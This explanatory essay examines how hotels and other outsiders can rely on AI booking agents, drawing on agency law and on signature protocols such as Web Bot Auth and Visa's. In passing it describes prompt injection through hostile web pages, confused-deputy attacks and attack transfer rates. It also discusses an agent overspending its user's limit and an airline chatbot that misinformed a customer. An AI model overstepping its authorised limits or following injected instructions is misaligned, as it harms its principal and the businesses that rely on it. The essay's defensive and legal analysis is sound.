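Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean the link from an action to the person behind it, and "thick" identity to mean the separation of one agent from another. They expect the law to need both, because lightly supervised agents will sometimes do things that penalties on their owners fail to prevent. The hotel can mostly manage with thin identity, since both copies lead back to the traveller. But it can't tell from her identity whether the other copy has already used up the permission, so somebody has to keep a count that both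 hotels can consult.

The model behind an agent can also change while the name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently stood for. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the company's safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024. Its changelog recorded an upgrade, but software that checked only the name would have missed it. Providers can also alter an agent's behaviour without changing the model, by editing its standing instructions or safety filters.

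Outsiders can detect some of this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services with hourly requests for more than four months, looking for sudden shifts in the probabilities that each model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose files are public and which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details when asked about earlier suspected changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift from a provider swapping in a different model. One test for swaps can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions, but other research found such tests unreliable when the substitution is subtle. The hotel could rarely use either method, because it sees an agent's bookings but has no direct access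 to the model.

When a traveller's booking agent gets a new model, her permission still stands, just as a car with a new engine still belongs to the same owner. But trust based on the agent's past behaviour may no longer be justified. If a hotel let the agent skip the deposit after a hundred good bookings, it is now relying on a record produced by the old model.

### What an agent can do for a stranger

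Agents can also make a stranger's job easier in ways that objects can't. Someone who finds a box of books on the pavement can't ask it whether the owner meant to give the books away, but the hotel can ask the agent whether $600 includes tax, and the agent can check with the traveller. The agent can also read the hotel's cancellation rules before every booking.

Some lawyers, including O'Keefe (2025) in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, support designing AI agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. O'Keefe acknowledges that the law places duties on persons, so telling AI systems to follow it is at present a bit like telling cows or rocks to. He is right about duties, but engineers can build an agent that, unlike a rock, reads a rule and acts on it.

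An agent can also present proof. Bucci and colleagues propose that services ask for evidence that a request is authorised, rather than for the requester's identity. The traveller's agent could deliver a document that she signed, and the hotel could check it without trusting the agent. The hotel should give less weight to the agent's answers to questions, because they may be mistaken or may come from a hostile web page. If the agent writes that $600 includes tax, the hotel should ask where the traveller's signed terms confirm it.

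### Four borderline cases

A vending machine is a passive object, but its owner wants strangers to buy from it, not just leave it alone. Customers do so without knowing who owns the machine or whether the owner approved the price. They don't need to know, because everyone gets the same offer, the machine stands where the owner put it, and they risk only the price of a drink. The hotel's own booking page works in much the same way. The hotel's difficulty therefore comes from requests that vary and involve enough money or private data that mistakes could do serious harm, not from the need for cooperation alone.

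Now suppose the traveller writes a short script that books the cheapest room under $600 from a fixed list of hotels. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, point out that people can formally verify a rule-based program, which means proving that it does what its specification requires. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Unless it has a bug, the script will also ignore any instructions on a web page. But someone can still copy it, run it twice, rewrite it overnight or let it use the traveller's login. The hotel may receive the same request from the script as from an agent, so a proof about the script reassures the traveller much more than the hotel.

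Guide dogs use some judgement of their own, even refusing a command that would lead their handler into traffic, and a stranger with food may be able to distract one. People owe it to the handler to leave the dog alone, and a restaurant owes it to the handler to let the dog in. A waiter needs very little information to do this. In the United States, restaurants generally have to admit guide dogs and can't demand papers for them. The law sets one rule for all guide dogs instead of requiring a decision about each, even though some people will pass off a pet as a guide dog. This works because a guide dog always needs the same thing and its handler is there to answer for it. The traveller's agent, by contrast, might need almost anything, and she can't answer for it while she is asleep.

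The same self-driving car can be treated as a passive object in some situations but not in others. It picks its own route, gets new software overnight and may misread a sign that someone has tampered with. A pedestrian can still treat it much like any other car, because she knows from the usual rules of the road what to expect and what to do. But if the car drives itself into a paid garage, the garage's operator can't treat it as just an object, because he wants to know who will pay and who is liable for a scratched bumper.

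### A difference of kind or of degree?

Security engineers can fairly reply that most of these problems are old. South says that an agent which uses outside services is at its core a client application, and that the usual principles of authentication and authorisation apply. South also says in the same paper that agents "differ fundamentally from traditional software", so South's position is that these principles have to handle unfamiliar behaviour.

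Even the problem of outsiders misusing an agent's authority predates language models, and is known as the confused deputy problem. In Bucci and colleagues' version, Bob runs a service that turns people's source code into working programs. A user names the file to read and the file to write the result to. Alice may read Bob's billing log but not change it. She names the log as the file to write to, and the service overwrites it because it runs with Bob's permissions.

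Arbel and colleagues argue that calling agents "mere tools" explains less and less. Someone who asks an agent to organise a poetry reading may never think about the venue, the guest list or a clash of dates. If no human decided these things, the simplest description is that the agent decided them. They add that this doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Saying that the agent decided needn't change who has to pay, either. A paper by Gervais and Nay, as summarised by the law firm Jones Walker, separates an AI system's legal status from the question of whose act its behaviour counts as. The law can decide whose act it was without making the system a legal person, so a court could hold a traveller to a booking her agent made without ruling on the agent's legal status.

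Most of the differences are of degree, but the combination is new. A human booking clerk can choose his own methods, overstate his authority, fall for a trick or pass the job to a colleague, but nobody can copy him or replace him overnight under the same name. People can copy or replace a script that way, but they can't talk it into a new plan. An agent has all these weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy may work on thousands. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models.

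The best argument for a difference of kind is that language models mix instructions and data by design. Conventional software keeps its control logic separate from the untrusted text it handles, as Zhou and Zhang note, and a programmer who finds a place where the two mix can usually fix it. Schneier holds that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, although blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. One of his readers objected that this may be true only of current designs, which feed trusted and untrusted text to the model in a single stream. If so, better designs may turn this into a difference of degree as well. Until then, the safest limits are those that ordinary software enforces outside the model. For example, Bucci and colleagues advise that someone who only wants an agent to check her bank balance shouldn't give it permission to spend the money.

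## How the law lets outsiders rely on an agent's authority

When an agent exceeds its limits, somebody has to bear the loss. If the traveller's agent books a $900 room when her limit is $600, either she pays $300 more than she intended or the hotel loses a booking it thought it had. Courts have settled similar disputes about human agents for centuries, and their decisions depend largely on what the outsider knew, or could easily have found out, about the agent's limits.

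### Actual and apparent authority

American courts often follow the definitions in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown it, that the principal wants it to act as it does. It has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes the two by whose belief counts, the agent's or the third party's.

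Actual authority protects an agent who does what the principal wanted, including sensible things the principal didn't spell out. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant told to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for at most $100. The postal service charges $75 and a courier charges $95. If the post has been unreliable lately, the assistant can reasonably choose the courier. If the assistant spends $150, he may have to cover the extra $50 himself.

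Apparent authority protects outsiders, who can't see a company's private instructions to its agent. A company that gives an employee the title of vice-president, business cards and purchase orders has to honour the contracts that outsiders would expect such a person to sign, even if it privately told him not to sign them. The company is held responsible because it chose him and can correct a false impression more easily than each outsider can investigate it.

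The impression of authority has to come from the principal, because agents can't create apparent authority by vouching for themselves. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states this explicitly and also requires the third party to show that it reasonably relied on the impression and was harmed as a result. In New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone*, a child broke a leg at a trampoline park, and the park tried to enforce a waiver that someone else had signed for the child's parent. The park argued that the signer had seemed to have authority, but the appeal court held that the evidence so far did not entitle the park to rely on that.

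The hotel therefore gains little legal protection by asking the agent whether it may spend $900. It needs something from the traveller herself.

### A $900 room and a $600 limit

Suppose the traveller signs a document saying that this agent books hotels for her, but tells only the agent about her $600 ceiling. The agent has no actual authority to spend $900. But if the hotel has seen the document, $900 is an ordinary price there, and nothing else looks odd, the hotel can reasonably believe the agent has that authority. The traveller would then probably owe the full amount. A human agent might owe her the extra $300, but software has no money, so she would have to seek it from the software's provider, whose terms of service may limit what she can recover.

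If the document states the ceiling, the hotel can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $900, so the traveller owes nothing unless she accepts the booking. She probably doesn't owe $600 either, because nobody agreed to let this room at that price.

A harder case is a document that omits the ceiling but gives an address where the hotel's software could look it up in a second. A New York jury instruction published by NYSBA (2020), the state's bar association, requires anyone dealing with an agent to make reasonable efforts to learn the actual scope of its authority. For a business, the standard is what a person of ordinary prudence who knows that trade would do. A hotel that ignored an address printed on the document would struggle to meet this standard. If the address were not on the document and no other hotel checked it, the hotel's failure to check would be easier to defend. What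 counts as reasonable will therefore change as checking becomes common.

One way to judge whether a check is worth making is to compare its cost, *c*, with the average loss it prevents. If a fraction *p* of bookings exceed their limits and each of those causes a loss *L*, the check is worthwhile when *c* < *pL*. If one booking in a thousand exceeds its limits and causes a loss of $300, *pL* is 30 cents, so a one-cent lookup is worthwhile but a phone call that takes $5 of a receptionist's time is not.

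Riedl and Desai infer that a third party doesn't have to verify anything, because a human agent implicitly guarantees his own authority and has to compensate a third party who loses money because he lacked it. Their inference is hard to reconcile with the New York instruction. It also depends on having somebody to sue, and an AI agent's guarantee is worthless unless a company backs it.

If the traveller has given the hotel no sign that the agent has authority, the hotel can't claim apparent authority, but it may have other arguments. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a person who carelessly leads others to think that someone is acting for her, or who learns of the mistake and does nothing, can be liable to those who change their position because of it. A traveller who read the hotel's confirmation and ignored it for a week would be in a weak position. Even if the hotel doesn't know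 that the agent acts for anyone, the traveller can't rely on private limits that give the agent less authority than the hotel would reasonably have assumed had it known about her.

Withdrawing permission raises the same problem. If the traveller cancels her trip at two in the morning and tells the agent, the agent's actual authority ends, but its apparent authority lasts as long as the hotel can reasonably believe that nothing has changed. If the agent, or a copy of it that never received the message, books a room at three, she may still have to pay.

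### The Roman shop sign

Roman law let customers sue a shop's owner over contracts that the shop's manager had made. The details survive in the Digest, a collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. The jurist Ulpian explained that since owners profit from what their managers do, they should answer for it too. But an owner answered only for the kind of business he had put the manager in charge of. If he had appointed someone to buy goods and the man sold some instead, the sale did not bind him.

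An owner could also forbid people to deal with the manager at all by putting up a sign. According to Ulpian, the owner had to write it in plain letters that people could read from the ground, in Greek or Latin depending on the place, and put it in front of the shop rather than somewhere out of the way. A customer who claimed that he couldn't read, or hadn't noticed the sign, lost his case, because plenty of other people could read it.

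If rain or age destroyed the sign, or a passer-by took it down, the owner bore the risk and the customer could sue. The customer could also sue if the manager removed the sign to deceive a customer, unless the customer was in on the fraud. By the same reasoning, the traveller would be responsible if her agent sent the hotel the page that lets the agent book rooms but left out the page that states its limit.

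Owners could also set finer limits, such as requiring customers to leave a pledge or to deal with the manager only through a certain person. But an owner who kept changing his mind about whom the manager could deal with lost all protection from his prohibitions, because Ulpian thought customers shouldn't be misled. A traveller can easily change her agent's ceiling every few minutes, so this part of the rule may be more useful now than it was in Rome.

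### The German Prokura

German law lets businesses grant a power of representation, the *Prokura*, whose terms outsiders hardly need to read. Its holder can carry out almost any transaction involved in running a commercial business, according to *Authorizations in Germany*, a guide from the Hamburg chamber of commerce (IHK). *Anforderungen an den Nachweis der Vertretungsmacht* (Koerber and Effer-Uhe, 2009) adds that this means any commercial business, not just the kind the firm runs. The main exceptions are selling or mortgaging land, which requires express permission, and fundamental decisions such as winding up the company.

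Private limits the owner sets on this power don't bind outsiders. In IHK's example, a merchant and an employee agree that the employee will only buy goods, but the employee sells some. The sale binds the merchant, who can seek compensation from the employee. Austria had the same rule, and in OGH (1979) its Supreme Court held that outsiders generally need not investigate such limits. At most, carelessness counts against outsiders who could have recognised that the holder of the power was deliberately harming the business.

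The firm's owner has to enter the Prokura in the public commercial register. The power is valid as soon as the owner grants it, so registration is mainly a way to inform others. The entry matters more once the owner dismisses the holder. If the owner forgets to delete it, an outsider who doesn't know of the dismissal can still rely on the power.

German firms that want to grant narrower powers can use an ordinary commercial authority, which they don't have to register. Private limits on it bind only outsiders who knew or should have known about them, which is closer to the American rule. When a shop owner hires an assistant, the assistant gets a standard authority to make the sales usual in such a shop, so customers don't have to ask whether the assistant is authorized.

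The Roman sign and the Prokura correspond to the two lessons from property law. The Roman owner could set his own limits on an agent's authority but had to make them easy to find. The law fixes what a Prokura covers, so outsiders need to learn it only once.

Neither the traveller nor her agent could use a Prokura today, because only commercial businesses can grant one and only human beings can hold one. It would also be reckless to give such a broad power to an agent that a hostile web page might divert. A firm grants a Prokura to a manager it knows well, who may have to pay for what he does wrong. But a legislature could define a much smaller fixed power, such as booking accommodation up to a stated price. The joint Prokura, which lets a firm require an inexperienced holder to act with a second one, is also a useful model. A similar power for AI agents could require a person to approve large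 bookings, in a form that every hotel would recognise.

### What carries over to AI agents

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats agency law as a guide to the problems AI agents cause and to possible remedies, rather than as law that courts can apply to them directly. The first problem is that agents often know more than their principals. An employer may not know how competent a job candidate is, or whether an employee has done the work. The law requires human agents to disclose relevant information to their principals. That duty is hard to apply to an AI agent because researchers can't reliably establish what its model "knows".

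The second problem is that instructions are always incomplete. In Kolt's example, someone tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, without saying which platform to use, what to sell or how to advertise it. A human agent has to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. But the usual ways of controlling human agents don't transfer well to AI agents. Pay and the threat of prison don't by default influence an AI agent, and it may work too fast for anyone to supervise.

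Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time monitoring, logs of what agents do, and access for outside auditors. These would help users and regulators more than they would help the hotel. With an identifier, the hotel would know it is dealing with an agent, and a log could settle an argument afterwards, but neither would show the $600 ceiling before the hotel confirms the room.

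The article also warns about copying the rules on liability for accidents. Under those rules, a principal's liability often depends on how much she controls the agent, so people who run AI agents could reduce their liability by controlling them less. Apparent authority avoids this problem because it depends on what the principal led others to believe.

Riedl and Desai focus more on the outsider who deals with an agent. Computer scientists usually describe two parties, the agent and the person who sets its goal. Agency law adds the outsider, who wants to know whether the agent has a principal and whether that principal can pay. A human agent who conceals that he is acting for someone else can become personally liable for the deal, which gives him an incentive to disclose the principal. Software lacks this incentive. Riedl and Desai propose that developers who train models to be honest should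 treat disclosing the principal as part of honesty.

Their example is a bot that reserves restaurant tables and resells them. A restaurant might accept a booking from a regular customer's AI agent but not from a reseller, and without disclosure it can't tell them apart. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may have no one to pursue except the bot's developer.

For ordinary purchases, Riedl and Desai expect existing payment systems to handle much of this. A shop already asks for a card, and the card company checks whether the buyer can pay. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the bank can often reverse the payment. But the card company will approve a $900 booking on a card with a $5,000 credit limit, whatever spending limit the traveller gave her agent. Reversing the payment is convenient for consumers, but here it would make the hotel bear a loss it had no way to prevent, even if the traveller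 had hidden her spending limit and the hotel had done nothing wrong.

### Can software be an agent in law?

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that the whole analogy between AI agents and legal agents is misleading. The legal definition requires an agent to agree to act for the principal. Software can't make agreements, own property or lose a professional licence. It can't give the user undivided loyalty either, because it also has instructions from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the developer who built a product on it.

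The paper also rejects the idea that the software is a sub-agent of the provider. A sub-agent would be personally liable to the user and would have to put the user's interests ahead of the provider's. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the provider, which would then be fully responsible for what its software does. A hotel would welcome this, since it could sue a company with assets. The provider's terms of service might limit what the traveller can claim, but they wouldn't normally bind a hotel that never accepted them.

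These objections are strongest against the idea that software owes duties to its user, and weaker against letting outsiders rely on a principal's choice of agent. Many Roman shop managers were slaves, whom the law treated as property and whom nobody could sue. Ulpian held that it made little difference whether a manager was free or enslaved, because the customer's claim rested on the owner's decision to put him in charge. The rule shows that a legal system can protect people who rely on an appointment without giving the appointee any legal duties. Slaves are a poor model for software in most ways, because they were human beings who could understand an order.

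Treating the software as a tool wouldn't help the traveller who kept her limit secret. A comment in the full Restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in unforeseen ways. On that view, the $900 booking is her own act, as if she had typed the wrong number into a form. She could still argue that the booking was a mistake, but that argument usually works best when the other side knew or should have known of the mistake, so what the hotel could see would still matter.

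The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can make a contract even if no human knew about it. A federal statute followed in 2000, with the condition that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind. Under these laws, the traveller can't escape the booking merely because software made it, but the laws don't settle whether she is still bound when a program exceeds its instructions.

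The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting, a 2024 template for national legislation, comes closer. It bars the other party from relying on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A ceiling that the hotel could read would be good evidence of what the traveller expected. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent concerned access to Amazon's computers, not whether an agent had committed its user to a purchase.

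### The airline chatbot that promised a refund

Customers can also be the outsiders, as when a company's software makes them a promise. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. It suggested that he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. He later learned from Air Canada employees that the airline didn't allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

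Air Canada argued that its chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal rejected this argument (McMillan, *A Word of Caution*). It found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

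The tribunal held the airline liable for careless advice, so it didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules. But apparent authority exists to protect people in Moffatt's position. The airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, and he couldn't see what the airline allowed it to promise.

Air Canada had published the correct rule, and DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* notes that the chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it. The airline was still liable because, according to Business Law Today's summary of the reasoning, customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. The decision comes from a tribunal rather than a court and involves a consumer with a few hundred dollars at stake. A court might be less willing to excuse a hotel chain that handles thousands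 of bookings by agents if it failed to check for such contradictions.

### Does publishing a limit shift the risk?

In the hotel example, publishing the ceiling moves the loss from the traveller to the hotel. Principals therefore have a good reason to publish, but third parties have a reason not to look, since a hotel that has read the limit can no longer claim to have been misled. A rule that protected everyone who was actually ignorant would reward hotels for switching off the software that reads limits. Ulpian avoided this by refusing to listen to customers who said they hadn't noticed the sign, and the New York instruction avoids it by requiring reasonable efforts.

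One objection is that people don't read such warnings. Moffatt had a link to the right answer and still relied on the wrong one, and it would be unfair to treat every sentence on a company's website as a warning that customers have understood. The Roman sign was fairer because customers had to walk past it, and it needed only a few words to forbid them from dealing with the manager.

A booking system can read a spending limit on every request, which a person would tire of doing, and signed payment mandates aim to put the limit in the request itself. But if travellers publish their limits in different places and in their own wording, the hotel's software may miss or misinterpret them. Ulpian's conditions are a reasonable test of when a published limit should count against a business: it has to be where customers will come across it, in a language they use there, and it has to stay up. For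 a hotel's software, that would mean a limit that arrives with the request or in an agreed place, uses terms the software can interpret, and still applies when the hotel confirms the room. A person who gets an email from somebody's agent has no such software, and deserves roughly the protection that Moffatt received.

Publishing a limit can also give the principal an unfair advantage. If the hotel confirms the $900 room anyway, the traveller isn't bound, but she can usually still approve the booking later. She might wait, then keep the room if prices rise and reject it if she finds a cheaper one. Riedl and Desai warn that third parties would stop dealing with agents if principals could accept the good deals and disown the bad ones. The hotel's best protection is to ask for her approval before it confirms anything above the limit. To do that, it needs a way to reach her, or at least a reply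 it can be sure came from her and not the agent.

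## Proving which agent is making a request

Before the hotel can hold anyone to a booking, it has to know who sent the request. When people say that an agent "identifies itself", they may mean only that the request comes from an agent and not a person. They may mean it comes from a particular provider's agent, so the hotel knows which company to complain to. Or they may mean it comes from a specific agent acting for a specific principal, such as the agent the traveller set to work last night to book her a room.

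If the hotel knows only that an agent is asking, it can send a plain price list instead of a page full of photographs. If it knows the provider, it can admit agents from a company whose agents have behaved well. If it knows the agent and the principal, it can send the bill to the right person. But an agent could prove all three claims and still have no permission to spend $900, because none of them includes the traveller's spending limit.

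### Names and addresses that strangers can borrow

With each request, web software normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. A provider can put its agent's name there, but so can anyone else. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, points out that many agents work through an ordinary browser such as Chromium and have to name that browser in the string so that pages display properly. This makes it awkward to use the string to identify the agent as well. Some providers would rather not identify their agents at all, as Perplexity's dispute with Amazon showed.

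Sites can also look at the network address a request came from, which is harder to fake because the site sends its reply there. A provider can publish a list of its addresses, and the hotel can admit only requests from those. However, many providers rent their computers from cloud companies, so the same address may appear on both the cloud company's list and the provider's, with little to prove who was renting it at the time. Somebody else may have the address next month. A provider can buy its own block of addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. The method doesn't work for an agent on the traveller's laptop, because the laptop shares an address with everything else in her home.

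Meunier and Major also consider having the agent share a secret with each site. A provider could manage this with a few partners, but with thousands of hotels it would have to replace secrets constantly, and each hotel would be another place a secret could leak.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth uses public-key signatures instead. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been developing it since October 2025. The provider keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its website, so it needs no earlier contact with the hotel.

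A signed booking request might look like this. The notes after the # marks are not part of the request.

```
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E...=:         # fingerprint of the booking form
Signature-Agent: sig="https://provider.example"   # where the keys are
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"   # what is signed
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig");
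    created=1799982000; expires=1799982060;      # valid for one minute
    keyid="ba3e64...";                           # which key to use
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc...=:                   # the signature itself
```

The agent's software collects the parts named in brackets: the type of request, the hotel's address, the page, the fingerprint of the form and the location of the keys. It adds the times, the key's identifier and the tag, and signs the resulting text with the private key.

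The hotel's server reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the provider's directory of public keys from a fixed location on that site. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches the identifier. Then it rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, verifies the signature and checks that the one-minute limit hasn't passed. It can store the keys for later requests. The draft's sample directory sets a storage limit of one day.

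If the provider's site is down and the hotel has no stored copy of the key, the hotel can't check the signature. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this as a separate outcome, neither valid nor invalid. They also advise sites to keep their stored keys when a fetch fails, because otherwise one outage could cancel a provider's keys everywhere at once.

The hotel has to store each key with the site it came from. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key on his own site and sends the hotel a request that correctly names that site, and the hotel stores the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but writes "provider.example" in the Signature-Agent line. If the hotel looks up stored keys by fingerprint alone, it will find his key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the provider. The provider can't detect or stop this, because the hotel never contacts its site. The draft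 therefore requires sites to look up the location and the key as a pair.

The sample signature covers more than the draft requires. A provider may leave the type of request, the page and the form out of the signature. Anyone who obtains such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same hotel until it expires. The draft recommends, but does not require, that signatures expire within 24 hours. Meunier and Major leave the form optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and because computing a fingerprint would force agents to hold back data they would otherwise send as they went. But a booking form contains the price, so a cautious hotel should refuse a signature that doesn't cover the form and ask for one that does, which the protocol allows.

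A thief who steals the private key is harder to stop. The provider can delete the matching public key from its directory, but a hotel that saved a copy an hour earlier may keep accepting the thief's signatures for the rest of the day. The draft provides no faster way to tell the hotel that the key has been deleted.

Web Bot Auth is well behind schedule. The working group's charter page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set April 2026 as the date for sending finished specifications to the IETF's steering group. The protocol's first working-group draft is dated 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. The delay isn't too surprising, since several engineers at a November meeting wanted the group to define its use cases before going further (IETF minutes, 2025).

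### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at provider.example signed the listed parts of the request. As Meunier and Major state, it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. A fraudster can register "provider-travel.example", publish keys there and sign every request correctly. If hotels block that domain, he can register another. The protocol is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

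This supports the claim about the provider if the hotel already knows which company owns each web address. If the request is signed, this also supports the claim that the sender is an agent. An unsigned request doesn't show whether the sender is an agent, because it may come from a person or from an agent whose provider chose not to sign.

The traveller isn't identified. The charter excludes authenticating the agent's user, and Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person. They prefer keys that represent a company or a role, so a provider with a million customers could sign for all of them with one key.

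A request can carry several signatures. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent operates a browser that runs on another company's servers, and both companies sign the request. The browser's signature covers the agent's, which proves that the browser forwarded a request containing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. If the traveller's agent recruited a helper in this way, the hotel might learn the helper's name but wouldn't learn that the traveller had banned helpers.

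The charter also limits the work to websites that mainly serve people. It excludes cases where the agent books through an interface built for software or negotiates with the hotel's own agent.

### Cards that describe an agent

A hotel that recognises provider.example may still want to know what that provider's agents are for. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public file, the Signature Agent Card, in which a provider describes its agent. The card can give a name, a contact address and the location of the keys. It can also state a purpose, such as "search", and whether the agent acts when a user asks it to or explores the web by itself. Another field gives the expected traffic, which in the sample card is an average of ten requests a second and a maximum of a hundred.

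Everything on the card is the provider's own claim, and the draft forbids readers to treat it as verified behaviour. The hotel can easily test some claims against its own records. If the provider states a rate of ten requests a second and the agent sends five hundred, the hotel can see this and slow the agent down. But it can't see what the provider does with the room prices afterwards, so it has to take the stated purpose on trust.

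One card would typically cover all of a provider's customers, so it can identify the provider but has no place for one customer's details, such as the traveller's $600.

The card is at an earlier stage than Web Bot Auth. The October version is a proposal by three engineers from Cloudflare and Amazon, not a working-group document, and it leaves several formats undecided, including the one for traffic. The two drafts also differ on how a request should point to a card. Meunier and Major's September text defines a label for this, while Guerreiro and colleagues wrote in October that the protocol prohibits such labels and that they assume the protocol will change.

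### Signing "browsing" or "paying"

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, has the agent sign a statement of what it is doing. Visa and Mastercard both built their systems on Web Bot Auth with Cloudflare's help, according to *Securing agentic commerce*, a post by Lohe and Allen on Cloudflare's blog. Agents register with the card network, which lists their public keys in its own directory. Each signature contains a tag, "agent-browser-auth" if the agent is looking at products and "agent-payer-auth" if it is paying. It also contains a nonce, a string that the agent uses only once. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, stores recent nonces and rejects repeats, so a thief can't reuse an intercepted signature. Web Bot Auth leaves this check up to each site.

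The tags let a hotel show its prices to any agent and reserve the payment page for registered ones. But an agent uses the same tag whether it pays $540 or $900. The tag indicates what the agent intends to do, and an agent can intend to pay without having permission.

The bigger change is who vouches for the agent. Under Web Bot Auth, a provider publishes its own keys, while shops using Visa's protocol check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents, as VentureBeat reports. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* promises merchants that a valid signature shows the agent comes from "a trustworthy source". Meunier and Major would not claim that much for any signature. Visa's assurance depends on how carefully it approves agents, since the cryptography is much the same as in Web Bot Auth.

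Visa's protocol also comes closer to identifying the principal. According to VentureBeat, the agent can send the shop payment details and data showing whether its customer already has an account there. According to The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe*, a separate system, Visa Payment Passkeys, links each purchase to a verified user and her specific instruction. That link supports the bank that issued the card, which may therefore have better evidence than the hotel of what the traveller wanted.

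The systems share foundations but aren't interchangeable. The September draft of Web Bot Auth requires the tag "web-bot-auth" and lets sites discard signatures with any other tag. The sample request in Lohe and Allen's post uses "web-bot-auth", so it would fail the check for Visa's tags that the post describes a few lines later.

### Declared identity and inferred identity

All these methods depend on the agent's cooperation. Network firms such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, can also infer what a visitor is from its behaviour, even if it doesn't identify itself. They can check how fast it moves between pages, whether it reads them in an order that people would, and whether its software behaves like the browser named in its requests.

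The result is a probability, and it can mislead when agents are rare. Suppose that a fraction *a* of a hotel's visits come from agents, that the classifier catches a fraction *d* of them, and that it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the people. The share of flagged visits that really come from agents is

*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

If 2% of 100,000 visits come from agents, and the classifier catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, it flags 1,900 agents and 980 people, so about a third of the flagged visitors are human customers. Behaviour alone also doesn't show whom an agent is acting for. An agent that works through the traveller's own browser is even harder to classify, because much of what the hotel sees is her ordinary software.

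A signature avoids these errors for agents that identify themselves but doesn't help detect agents that pose as people, so sites have reason to use both signatures and behavioural detection. Akamai announced that it would combine Visa's signatures with its own behavioural detection. The two methods also reinforce each other, because a hotel that knows which provider signed a request can record how that provider's agents behave.

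Cloudflare's plan places more trust in signed agents. Lohe and Allen describe an optional rule that would let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other protections against bots and attacks. This would make access much easier for legitimate agents, but an agent following hostile instructions from a web page still signs with the right key. A shop that switches off its other checks for signed visitors loses the chance to notice when one acts strangely. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* lists recognising legitimate agents without weakening fraud controls as an unsolved problem for merchants. Critics of signed identity also worry that the firms doing the checking will become gatekeepers.

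### Who signs today

According to an online explainer, *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent with Web Bot Auth, and Google has been experimenting with it. The explainer also lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel as already verifying the signatures. A site that uses one of these services may therefore be able to recognise signed agents without writing any code.

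The best figures come from payments. In July 2026, The Paypers reported that agents were making live purchases in Europe through Visa's system, with more than 30 card issuers and a few named merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com. By November, more than 175 issuers in 45 markets had joined Visa's testing programme, and over 140 participants were in a new phase for merchants and payment companies, according to The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance*. These figures count companies, many of which are still testing, so they are a poor guide to how much agent traffic carries a signature. For comparison, Akamai counted more than 25 billion requests from AI bots to commerce sites in two months of 2025.

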